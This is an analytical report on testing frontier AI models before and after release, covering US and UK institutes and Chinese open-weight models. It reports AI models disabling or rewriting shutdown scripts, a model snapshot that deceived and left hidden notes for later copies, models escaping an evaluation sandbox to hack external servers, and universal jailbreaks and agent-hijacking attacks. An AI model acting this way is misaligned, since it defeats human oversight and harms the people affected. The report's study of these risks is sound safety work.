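# Testing foreign-built frontier AI models only after release: what is lost and what can still be done

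## Who tests frontier models before release, and where that access stops

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. Companies that build these models test them for dangerous abilities, such as skill at breaking into computer systems, and some also give access to outside testers, which can be government institutes, other companies, universities or non-profits. The two government testers that matter most here are the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Both have tested American models before launch, but they normally test Chinese models only afterwards, when their findings can no longer affect the decision to launch.

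In 2025 the American company Anthropic gave UK AISI access to Claude Sonnet 4.5 before releasing it. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) puts the institute's time with the model at less than a week, but Anthropic could still have changed the model or held it back. By contrast, Z.ai, a Chinese company formerly known as Zhipu AI, released GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026, according to NIST, together with its weights, the numerical parameters that make up the model. CAISI assessed the model after its release, when anyone could already have downloaded a copy, and those copies could not be recalled whatever CAISI found.

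### From training to published weights

A developer trains a model, tests it internally, has outsiders test it, and then launches it as a hosted service. For some models, the developer also releases the weights. Each step leaves the developer with fewer options.

During training, the developer can still change almost everything about the model. It picks the data, can leave out whole subjects that would teach dangerous skills, and can stop the run if something looks wrong. An outsider could start testing at this stage, on checkpoints, which are versions of the model saved partway through training.

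Next, the company's own staff test the model for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. Safeguards are measures that limit misuse, such as trained refusals, filters on requests and answers, user checks and account monitoring. At this point the developer can train the model further, add or tighten safeguards, plan a launch to selected customers only, or shelve the model. Changing the original training data is much harder, since it may mean training the model again.

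Outside tests, where they happen, take place in the early testing window, the time before hosted launch when outsiders can test a model and the developer can still change, delay or withhold it. In principle the developer has the same options as during its internal tests, but the launch date limits how many are realistic. A few days may be enough to add a filter but not to retrain the model. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues point out that when testing starts that early, a model may change so much before launch that the testers end up with a different version from the one the public gets.

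Hosted launch is the day a model becomes available through its developer's app or programming interface, while the developer still runs it. After launch, the developer keeps a good deal of control. It can tighten filters, close accounts, swap in a retrained version, restrict the service to vetted customers or switch the model off. Sivesind (2026), in *Alert*, recounts how Anthropic switched off two models in June 2026 within hours of a US government order. But a developer cannot take back the answers that users already have.

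Weight release is the day the developer publishes the model's parameters. From then on, anyone with the hardware can copy, run and alter the model. The weights don't include the filters and account checks that ran on the developer's servers, and users can train the refusals out of their own copies. Sivesind writes that GLM-5.2's license lets anyone run it locally, without usage logs and without any way for Z.ai to see or shape what people do with it. Z.ai can still publish a warning or a safer successor, but it cannot recall the model.

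Developers sometimes launch a model before releasing its weights. Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 on August 14, 2026 but did not publish its weights until later, so anyone could test the model in the meantime. American developers never release the weights of most of their leading models.

What testing after release can achieve depends on how the model was released. While a model is available only as a hosted service, a finding can still lead the developer to fix or withdraw it, provided the finding reaches someone there who is willing to act. Once the weights are published, a finding can help with the next model and help everyone else prepare, but the current model stays in circulation unchanged.

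### What early testers get that the public does not

A good outside test depends on more than timing. If safeguards in the public product make the model refuse to write an attack program, a tester cannot easily tell whether it lacks the skill or has only been trained to refuse. Request limits may also allow too few runs for a reliable estimate. Charnock and colleagues, who surveyed published evaluation reports and the research literature, therefore split access into three parts: what testers can do with the model, what the developer tells them about it, and how long they have. They combine these parts into three Access Levels.

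| Level | What testers can do with the model | What the developer tells them | Time | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Query it before release, see its written reasoning, use checkpoints and versions without refusal training, turn filters on and off | System prompt, broad outline of the training data, statements about internal test results, list and performance of safeguards | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
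| AL2 | All of AL1, plus further training on the testers' own data, control over how the model picks words, log-probabilities, filter responses | All of AL1, plus detailed test methods and non-public settings for tools and data access | At least 20 business days | Significant jumps in capability |
| AL3 | All of AL2, plus full access to the model's internal values and training signals, and direct access to the filters | All of AL2, plus a breakdown of the datasets, full internal test reports and filter thresholds | More than 20 business days | Step changes, or launches that depend on the results |

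AL1 already includes what is probably the most important item for judging danger, the "helpful-only" model, a version without refusal training. With this model and the filters off, a tester can estimate the worst that a user might get out of the system if the safeguards failed. Written reasoning also helps with this estimate, because it can show whether the model did poorly because it refused or because it lacked the ability.

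AL2 mainly makes testing more accurate. Log-probabilities are the model's estimates, on a logarithmic scale, of how likely each possible next word is. Testers can use them to calculate how likely a harmful answer is, instead of collecting many answers and counting the harmful ones. Fine-tuning, which is further training on the testers' own data, brings out abilities that ordinary prompts miss. AL3 also lets testers look inside the network itself, which can uncover dangerous behavior that they would not find from questions and answers alone.

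Testers also need someone at the developer who can answer their questions. Charnock and colleagues suggest that the developer appoint a liaison to handle communication and coordinate the evaluation, as companies in other industries do for outside assessments. Some developers already provide similar help. OpenAI and Anthropic have given UK AISI and CAISI several versions of their filters and explained how the safeguards work and where they had known weaknesses. OpenAI also assured METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results.

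These levels are a proposal, and actual access is patchier than the table suggests. Outside testers of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week, a quarter of the time that even AL1 calls for. In one to three weeks, a team can run existing tests and find obvious problems, but it usually has no time to build new tests or repeat failed ones. As of January 2026, no developer appeared to have given outsiders more than 20 business days, and outsiders had not yet tried the deepest level of model access on a closed model. Testing before release may therefore be hurried and shallow, and any estimate of what is lost without it should be based on the testing that would actually have taken place.

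Published weights complicate the comparison further, because anyone who downloads GLM-5.2 can inspect its internal values, fine-tune it and run it as often as their hardware allows, with no deadline. That is roughly AL3 access to the model itself, and more than UK AISI had with Claude Sonnet 4.5. But a tester who starts after release still lacks the training data, the internal test reports and the chance to question the developers, and the results come too late to affect the launch.

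Deep access is also a security problem for the developer. A tester with a helpful-only model and a list of known weaknesses in the filters has what an attacker would want. Charnock and colleagues think that companies can manage this risk with non-disclosure agreements, temporary accounts and interfaces that keep the parameters on the developer's servers, but they have ordinary commercial relationships in mind. The worry is greater if the tester answers to the government of a rival bloc. A rival bloc is the group of states on the other side of a strategic contest, here mainly China versus the United States and its allies.

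### The American and British arrangements

Access in both countries rests largely on the developer's consent. According to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, Anthropic and OpenAI have let CAISI test models before deployment since 2024, and many of the other leading American developers joined later. CAISI was called the US AI Safety Institute until Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it under the CAISI name in June 2025. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The latest change fits an instruction to federal agencies, reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence."

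UK AISI works with the same American companies. It ran a joint pre-deployment test with its US counterpart in 2024, and both institutes have since tested the safeguards of OpenAI and Anthropic. A foreign institute can therefore get early access to American models without any power over the companies that build them, but both the companies and the US government have to be comfortable with the tester.

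In 2026 the White House added a second channel. Executive Order 14409 of June 2, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave several agencies 60 days to set up a voluntary process. Under this process, the government develops a classified benchmark for the cyber abilities of AI models. A developer can ask whether a model it is working on crosses the threshold for a "covered frontier model," and the director of the National Security Agency decides after consulting other officials. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the model goes to other "trusted partners," whom the developer and the government choose together. Those partners get the model early so that they can use it to strengthen critical infrastructure.

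The 30 days come before release to the trusted partners, not before release to the public, and the order sets no minimum length for either stage. The benchmark covers only cyber abilities, so a model could raise serious biological risks and still fall outside the definition. Under the order, none of this may be read as a mandatory license. President Trump was due to sign a stronger draft on May 21 but rejected it hours beforehand, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). BGR considered the final order a workable starting point but acknowledged that some would dispute the length of the review.

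It is hard to establish how the process works today. The White House announced on August 3 that it had finalized the framework, but it did not disclose the document, the testing metrics or the date on which companies would start using it, according to Wang (2026) in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*. The text was still secret on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The unknowns that Conner (2026) listed in mid-October in *The Many Open Questions* included which models the framework covers and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, UK AISI could lose some of its early access to American models.

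The left-leaning Center for American Progress argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the process is voluntary in name only. It notes that the Commerce Department put export controls on two Anthropic models ten days after the order, and that OpenAI then limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The argument is persuasive, because a company that has just watched a competitor lose its product will hesitate to decline a request. But this pressure depends on American jurisdiction, so Z.ai and DeepSeek have no comparable reason to give the US government an unreleased model.

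On September 29, 2026, Trump and the heads of six American AI companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) agreed on a voluntary accord that includes independent audits. On December 3 the companies accepted an end-of-month deadline for hiring external safety auditors, according to a Semafor story quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) also gives January dates for control standards and board reviews. Hiring an auditor does not by itself give anyone access to an unreleased model, and no Chinese company has signed the accord.

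CAISI's own position is also changing. The administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cites a report by The Information. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. In November, an Associated Press story carried as PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) described CAISI staff as informally reporting to a White House office and raised concerns about the center's independence. This may change little for American developers in the short run, but it would give a Chinese company deciding whether to show CAISI an unfinished model another reason to refuse.

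### Chinese models, Chinese testers

As of early December 2026, CAISI's public record contains no case of a Chinese developer giving a foreign institute access to a model before launch. NIST lists assessments of several DeepSeek models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, and of GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 later in the year. It does not describe any of them as a pre-deployment test, the term it uses for the joint American and British work. This is only moderate evidence that no Chinese developer has given such access, because the list would not include a confidential arrangement or one between a Chinese company and an institute in a third country. The question remains open, although a developer that had granted access would have had good commercial reasons to advertise it.

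Chinese testers face the same barrier with American models. Early access goes to evaluators whom the developers choose and, under the June order, to the US government and its trusted partners. A Chinese institute has no evident way into either group. After launch it can at most use a closed American model as a customer, on terms that the developer and the US government set and can change suddenly. In June 2026 the government banned foreigners from using Claude Fable 5, only days after Anthropic had released it to the public (Brennan Center, 2026). Chinese testers are also worse off than American ones after release, because CAISI can study a Chinese model in full once its developer publishes the weights, whereas the strongest American models stay closed.

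Outside testers in China do not necessarily get more access from Chinese developers than foreign testers do. Fangcun AI, a Beijing group whose core members come from Tsinghua University, tested DeepSeek V4.1 Flash-1017 in October 2026. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that DeepSeek provided no funding, free computing resources or non-public access, and that Fangcun used the same public interface as any paying customer. Fangcun was therefore in much the same position as CAISI.

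Fangcun still learned a fair amount from 34 evaluations of how the model behaves as an agent, carrying out long tasks with tools. When warned that shutdown was imminent, the model disabled the shutdown software in 39 percent of tests. This fell to 2 percent when the model was explicitly told to allow the shutdown. Fangcun also found the model safer than earlier DeepSeek V4 systems in several tests, including blackmail scenarios.

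The model often appeared to recognize that it was being tested, so its ordinary behavior may differ from its behavior in these results. A tester with deeper access could have examined this more closely. Fangcun also says it tested from October 4 to 25, although DeepSeek didn't release the model until October 17. Perhaps Fangcun spent the first two weeks testing the older V4 models it used for comparison. The model was already popular when the findings appeared. In the week after its release, it was the most-used model on OpenRouter, a platform that gives developers access to many models.

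The American research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models released between 2021 and September 15, 2026 by nine leading Chinese companies: Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), SemiAnalysis could match a published safety result to a specific model in 31 cases. The result was available at or before launch in only 9 cases, or 1.1 percent of the total. The researchers found no safety disclosure of any kind for 813 releases.

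The 857 releases came from nine companies, or about 95 each, so most of the models cannot have been at the frontier, and nobody would expect a full safety report for every minor variant. Even the 9 early cases may not have involved an outsider, because a published result can come from the developer's own staff. SemiAnalysis acknowledges that the companies could have tested privately. The count is good evidence that a foreign institute or a Chinese customer can usually read nothing about a model's safety on the day it launches, but much weaker evidence about how much private testing took place.

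## Three views of how much is lost

People who test, build and write about frontier models disagree about how much outsiders lose by testing models only after release. Some stress that a developer can fix a flaw before launch but can never recall published weights. Others doubt that a hurried test just before launch is worth much, especially since a model can do harm during development. Still others think that developers or governments could avoid much of the loss. Most of these people were not writing about testers from a rival bloc, so their arguments do not apply directly to cases such as CAISI testing Z.ai's models.

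### A serious loss: nobody can recall published weights

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* makes this argument most plainly. UK AISI writes that once a developer publishes a model's weights, the developer's options for disrupting misuse, repairing safeguards and withdrawing the model are "lost permanently." For a model with dangerous abilities, it calls the result a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse."

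Even very good safeguards do not solve this because people who host a model themselves can get around them, as CAISI notes in its assessment of GLM-5.2. When UK AISI tested DeepSeek V4-Pro, the model occasionally refused a hacking task, mostly in reverse engineering, but complied after the testers repeated the request a few times.

DeepSeek accepts the premise too, according to Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*. Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organization, recently tested a DeepSeek model with and without the safeguards on a provider's servers. The model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40 percent of the time without them and 12 percent of the time with them, as ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports. If DeepSeek responded with a better filter, it would help only where the filter runs. A repair that also covers downloaded copies has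 to be made in the weights before the company publishes them.

Joshua Saxe's *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* describes what published weights change for an attacker. Until GLM-5.2 came out, someone who wanted a frontier model's help with hacking had to keep a supply of fake accounts and get around the model's refusals. The provider also logged everything, so investigators who caught on later could see the attacker's methods, goals and targets. Saxe thinks this risk held many attackers back. An attacker can run GLM-5.2 on eight Nvidia H200 chips "in a warehouse somewhere," with no log that a defender will ever see. Saxe expects a black market in access to such models, like the existing ones in malware and stolen passwords.

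Low prices make the problem worse. UK AISI estimates that one long run on its simulated corporate networks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although V4-Pro did not get as far as the other two.

After Z.ai launched GLM-5.3, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open-weight models with hacking skills near the state of the art would likely "significantly accelerate the threat landscape," according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. OpenAI competes with Z.ai and keeps the weights of its leading models private, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion. UK AISI has no such interest and also praises open weights for privacy, low cost and their use in safety research.

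All this shows that the time before weight release is valuable, but not that a foreign tester would use it well. The developer's own staff, or a tester in its own country, might find the same flaw. The loss is serious only if a foreign tester would find something the others had missed and the developer would act on it. Saxe wants defenders to adopt AI faster, even if that sometimes lets attackers reach the closed models too, and he doesn't call for more testing.

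### A small loss: early tests are weak and the danger starts sooner

American testers who get early access often describe it as limited. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that some of them now have days instead of weeks. They often share a single connection to the model with other testers and soon hit its usage caps, so they cannot run large evaluations before launch. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, attributes these problems to companies giving access voluntarily. "As a result, you have to stay on their good side," Chan told Axios. Testers in that position will find it hard to demand a delay, and a tester from a rival bloc would presumably have even less influence.

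METR itself made a more basic argument in January 2025. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) begins with crash tests for cars and choking tests for toys. These tests take place before sale because the main danger is to the buyer. A powerful AI model can endanger the public while it is still inside the company, and METR describes three ways in which this could happen:

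- Thieves could steal the weights and use the model themselves.
- Employees could misuse it in secret, for ideological or practical reasons.
- The model could pursue goals that nobody intended, sabotage research or copy itself out of the company's computers, possibly even during training.

A test shortly before launch comes too late for much of this. METR adds that a company can end customer misuse by taking the model offline and end the risks of internal use by stopping that use. But once the company has trained the model, someone could steal the weights even if the company never uses it again. METR's point complicates the case about published weights, because it makes training the first step that is hard to reverse. Releasing the weights then makes a leak certain, where before it was only possible.

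Something close to METR's third danger happened in July 2026, when OpenAI models escaped the sealed environment of an internal evaluation, reached a machine with an internet connection and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) points out that this happened before the window for an outside audit opened. Anthropic later reported that its own models had attacked three organizations. Both companies learned of the breaches only days or weeks afterwards, according to Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models*. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the testing organization Apollo Research, concluded in a post quoted by Axios that "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm."

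Late testers can also study published weights in depth, with no deadline and no need for the developer's consent. In *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*, Hanna Foerster, a doctoral student in computer science at Cambridge, told Hall that some providers give special access to researchers who study defense, but that academics who study attacks find it much harder to get. Open models are another option for them. A foreign tester might well learn more about a model in four unhurried months after launch than in four rushed days before it.

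None of these people concludes that testing before launch is useless. METR calls it probably necessary and says it can prevent many harms, such as cybercrime by customers and the mass spread of knowledge about weapons of mass destruction. METR wants companies to test earlier, at the latest before widespread internal use, and Axios presents Hobbhahn's remark as an argument for outside testing during training. If they are right, a foreign tester without early access misses more than the last few days before launch, and getting access for those few days would recover less than people might hope. For example, CAISI could not stop thieves from breaking into DeepSeek's servers by testing a finished model the week before launch.

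The argument also applies well to theft and loss of control but poorly to misuse by the public, because the public can't use a model until it launches. Misuse is the danger that UK AISI and Saxe have in mind.

### A loss that developers and governments could partly avoid

When a developer releases a model in stages, an outsider who misses the first release decision may still be in time for the second. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai said it would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the model's safeguards. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, said that to his knowledge no Chinese lab had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*.

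DeepSeek has gone further on paper. On December 3, 2026, it published a summary of its risk policy, which requires separate approvals for hosting a model and for releasing its weights, so a model approved for hosting can still be refused a weight release. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) lists four risk areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. DeepSeek rates each model in each area, and before it publishes any weights it tests the model without the safeguards that run on its servers.

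The ratings depend on what other companies have already released. A model in L1, the lowest tier, is weaker than the strongest downloadable model, and DeepSeek can publish its weights under normal procedures. An L2 model matches or beats the strongest downloadable model but is weaker than the leading closed ones. DeepSeek must then analyze how close it comes to the company's red lines, reduce the risks, consider a phased rollout and get approval from its ethics committee. An L3 model reaches the level of the leading closed models in any area, and DeepSeek can publish its weights only with documented evidence of a sufficient safety margin.

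Comparing models in this way makes sense because one more model adds little danger if attackers can already download something better. But the threshold for special approval rises whenever any company publishes a stronger model, so a model that would have needed approval in June could pass as routine in December without having become any safer.

The policy also leaves most of the judgment to the company. DeepSeek relies on expert opinion instead of fixed numerical limits and does not promise to publish its full analysis for top-tier models, according to ChinaTechNews. The ethics committee has at least seven members from management and teams such as safety, legal, product and operations, and invites outside experts when it sees a need. Liu adds that nobody yet knows whether companies will keep such promises when they conflict with commercial interests. Separate approvals also do not guarantee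 outsiders any time for testing, since DeepSeek could grant both on the same day.

Still, DeepSeek commissioned Concordia AI to evaluate DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 independently, according to Cheng (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*. Fangcun AI, by contrast, had only the public interface. The number in the model's name suggests a version from August 13, so Concordia's report, published on November 25, probably appeared more than three months after release. Concordia is also a Chinese organization. The case therefore shows that outsiders can negotiate with DeepSeek, but not that a foreign government institute could get access before launch.

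Governments could also require access. *Regulate, Don't Ban* proposes that the United States admit any model to its market, American or Chinese, only after it passes tests for cyber risks, biological weapons and escape from human control. In China, anyone who wants to offer a model to the public must already submit it first to the Cyberspace Administration of China, which checks it against the country's content rules. Chinese developers are therefore used to showing unreleased models to a government, though to their own and mainly for checks on political content. The proposed American rule would keep law-abiding companies from using a model that failed, but a developer in Beijing could still publish the weights, and criminals could use them without market approval.

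Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, wants regulators to be able to hold back a high-risk model until independent tests show it is acceptably safe. An international agency would check each country's rules, and countries without approved rules could not import the most advanced AI chips. The plan depends on countries wanting those chips and being unable to get them any other way. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, whose author led AI diplomacy at the State Department, says Chinese developers already smuggle American-designed chips and use data centers abroad. If so, the incentive is weaker than Belfield assumed. The plan would also require the United States to offer China chips it now withholds.

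China's government could act most easily. Webster (2026) writes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Beijing can certainly stop Chinese companies from publishing weights. Chinese experts have told Webster that American companies will probably run into new dangers first because they are ahead, and Chinese officials may believe this gives them time to block a release or demand specific fixes. Webster also infers that officials did not see the open releases of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk. A foreign finding might change their minds about a later model, but only if they trusted the finding.

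Some of the delay has nothing to do with access. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* gives a first-hand account of CAISI testing DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release in January 2025. The results then sat inside the Commerce Department for months because its leaders could not decide what to do with them. The department could have avoided that delay without DeepSeek's help.

### A worked example

A simple calculation shows where these views part. Suppose that a new model gives novices working help with attacks on hospital networks, and that the developer's own staff have missed this. The harm that an outside test prevents through the developer is:

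D × A × S × H

D is the chance that the test finds the flaw. A is the chance that the developer then acts on the finding. S is the share of the total harm the developer can still prevent at that point, and H is the total harm the flaw would cause if nobody responded.

Governments, defenders and users can also act, even without the developer's cooperation. For example, a government can warn hospitals, and hospitals can repair their networks. This adds a second term, D × W × H, where W is the share of the harm that they prevent because of the finding. To avoid double counting, W excludes harm that the developer prevents.

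**Every input below is invented** to show how the formula behaves, so the results are not estimates. H is 1,000 units of harm in each row.

| When the test takes place | D | A | S | W | Prevented through the developer | Prevented by others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before hosted launch | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| After launch, while the model is only hosted | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.10 | 90 | 50 | 140 |
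| After weight release | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 7 | 70 | 77 |

D rises down the table because later testers have more time and, after weight release, access to the weights. A falls because a developer with paying customers has more to lose from changing the model. S falls a little after launch because some users do harm before the fix arrives. It falls almost to zero after weight release because the developer can then repair only its own service. W is lowest for the early test because testers often have to keep its findings confidential.

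When only the developer's response is counted, the test after weight release prevents 96 percent less harm than the early test. Including the second term narrows the gap to about 62 percent, or 123 units. Considering only what the developer can still do therefore overstates the loss.

The formula simplifies in two ways. First, it ignores that a tester who comes early can usually test again later, so under these inputs early access is worth at least 123 units. Second, it multiplies averages, which can mislead because developers probably take grave findings more seriously than minor ones. For example, two flaws might be equally likely. One would cause 1,900 units of harm, and the developer would have a 0.9 chance of fixing it. The other would cause 100 units, with a 0.1 chance of a fix. Multiplying the average harm of 1,000 by the average chance of 0.5 gives 500 units prevented, but the true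 average is 860.

**Published weights and S.** UK AISI and CAISI are referring to S in the bottom row. Hardly anyone disputes that it is low, and cutting it from 0.05 to zero removes only 7 units. The loss is very large only if early tests also work. If A before launch were 0.8 instead of 0.5, the early test would prevent 308 units, about four times as much as the late one. But the inability to recall weights is no evidence that developers listen to early testers.

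**Weak early tests.** The testers who told Axios about short testing windows dispute the top row's value for D, and Chan's remark about staying on good terms with the companies casts doubt on its value for A. METR and Hobbhahn dispute S because some of the harm comes before launch or by routes that a launch decision doesn't affect. If D and A are both 0.2 and S is 0.5, the early test prevents only 30 units of harm, including the part that others would prevent anyway, while the late test still prevents 77. Early access would then add at most 30 units, and a tester with a limited budget would do better to spend it on testing published weights.

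**Staged release and required access.** A developer that holds back its weights raises S for anyone who tests the hosted model in the meantime. A should also be higher if the developer has promised to decide about the weights separately or a regulator can make it wait. Suppose two weeks of testing give a D of 0.4, A is 0.5, and S and W keep their middle-row values. The total is then 160 units, which recovers about two thirds of the gap between the early test and the test after weight release. If the developer releases the weights before reading the findings, S drops to its bottom-row value.

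H affects every row equally, so it does not change which test is better. It does determine how much effort early access deserves, and here Saxe and Webster disagree. Saxe thinks that GLM-5.2 lets a wide range of attackers work unseen on eight chips. Webster, responding to a related worry, notes that the most capable models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to run at full capacity, and that an attacker also needs skill and a motive. Both can be right about the hardware, because models differ greatly in size. GLM-5.3, which Z.ai built from GLM-5.2 without changing its architecture, has 753 billion parameters, while Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion.

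H should also count only the harm that a particular model adds. If attackers can already download an equally capable model, even a perfect early test of the next one prevents little harm. In Hall's article, Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, makes a similar point about American restrictions, which he says are unlikely to keep comparable abilities from malicious actors elsewhere once capable models are freely available. DeepSeek's L1 tier follows the same logic.

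The formula ignores the benefits of a release, which a delay would postpone. When Hugging Face investigated the July break-in, a closed American model refused to analyze the intrusion data because the requests looked like hacking. The company then ran GLM-5.2 on its own hardware and completed the analysis. Published weights can help the same defenders whose response W measures. Saxe's proposal to get better AI to defenders faster would help them respond to a finding, and it would lower H even if nobody tested the model.

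Most of the disagreement is therefore about questions that evidence could settle. The first is whether outside tests before launch have ever made a developer change, delay or withhold a model when it would not have done so anyway. The second is whether flaws that outsiders find after launch are reported to the developer before the weights are released. The third is whether defenders can learn from the leading closed models what downloadable models will soon be able to do, early enough to prepare without seeing the Chinese model first. The fourth is how many governments, companies and users act when a late test gives them a reason to.

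## Whether early outside testing changes what developers release

Since 2025, outside testers with early access to American models have repeatedly found flaws that the developers then repaired, mostly in the filters and monitors around a model. In the best-documented cases, no outside test stopped a release by itself. The US government was behind the two most drastic interventions of 2026, the sudden withdrawal of Anthropic's newest models in June and the staggered launch of OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

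Much of the evidence comes from system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models, so developers largely decide what the public learns about outside testing.

### Claude Opus 4: advice against release

In 2025 Anthropic hired Apollo Research to look for sabotage and deception in an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4. Most of Apollo's tests told the model to pursue some goal "at any cost." The snapshot deceived more than any other frontier model Apollo had studied. In some runs it forged legal documents, left hidden notes for later copies of itself or tried to write self-spreading malware. Apollo thought these attempts would probably have failed in practice and that the model was not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It still advised against deploying the snapshot "either internally or externally," according to Anthropic's Claude 4 system card.

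Anthropic released a later version. Its own staff had already seen much the same behavior and traced most of it to the snapshot's tendency to obey harmful instructions in its system prompt, the text a business uses to set up the model for its own product. Anthropic then discovered that it had mistakenly left out the only fine-tuning dataset that contained harmful system prompts. It did not think this was the sole cause, and it made several changes to training to fix the problem. For example, early snapshots had almost always complied when a system prompt told them to help sell sham medical products. The final model complied about as rarely as earlier Claude models.

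The model therefore changed a great deal between Apollo's test and the launch, and in the direction Apollo wanted. But Anthropic already knew about the problem and would probably have fixed it without Apollo. Apollo added independent confirmation and a blunt public warning. Anthropic had no results from Apollo's tests on the final model, so it inferred from its own similar scenarios that the behavior was now roughly in line with that of other released models. A second round of testing by Apollo would have been much better evidence that the fix worked.

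A tester who got access only after launch would have lost little in this case, because the released model no longer had the flaw in a similar form. Early access would have mattered a great deal if Anthropic's staff had overlooked the flaw.

### ChatGPT Agent: flaws fixed after launch

OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, launched in July 2025, browses websites and carries out tasks on a computer for its user. CAISI found two serious flaws in it, very probably after the launch. OpenAI gives no date for the discovery, but according to its *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI used its early access to learn how the system was built and later attacked the released version. It found the flaws "in ongoing probing."

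The flaws could have let a skilled attacker take control of the computer systems the agent could reach during a session and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in. CAISI at first thought OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to attackers. It then combined the flaws with agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material the agent reads. The combined attack worked about half the time. CAISI reported it immediately, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

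In this case cooperation mattered more than timing. OpenAI knew the tester, had people ready to act on the report and still ran the product. CAISI's public record shows no comparable relationship with a Chinese developer. DeepSeek could technically repair its own hosted service as fast as OpenAI did after a report from abroad, but people who download a model run their own agent software, and each would have to install a fix.

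UK AISI started earlier, in May 2025, when it began attacking the safeguards meant to keep people from using ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 to make biological weapons. It continued through both launches. The institute broke a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and the institute tried again, with the two meeting about once a week. UK AISI produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. In response, OpenAI changed product settings, corrected how it enforced its policies and retrained some of its classifiers, the filters that sort harmful requests from harmless ones. By the end, UK AISI needed sophisticated techniques to get through, and it triggered so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker before the attack succeeded.

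Individual experts also tested ChatGPT Agent. VentureBeat reports that 16 researchers with doctorates relevant to biosafety submitted 110 attacks. Sixteen of the attacks exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds, and its engineers used them to write fixes before launch.

OpenAI concluded from this that continuing collaboration can yield more than testing once before launch. The company has an interest in presenting voluntary testing as a success, but UK AISI agreed that the safeguards had become substantially stronger.

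### GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6: repairs followed by new jailbreaks

UK AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, a method that gets around a model's safeguards on many different forbidden requests without being redesigned for each one. It worked on every malicious hacking request that OpenAI had flagged. OpenAI updated the safeguards several times in response, but a configuration problem kept UK AISI from checking how well the final version held up, according to The Decoder.

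GPT-5.6 got more outside testing. Four private organizations had access from June 3, 2026, more than a month before the broad launch on July 9. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the company mitigated all the problems these testers found before launch.

UK AISI tested the safeguards over several rounds and found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round, often within hours. Some let the model carry out long tasks, such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits, apparently with no loss of skill. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block the specific jailbreaks UK AISI reported, and launched the model although UK AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

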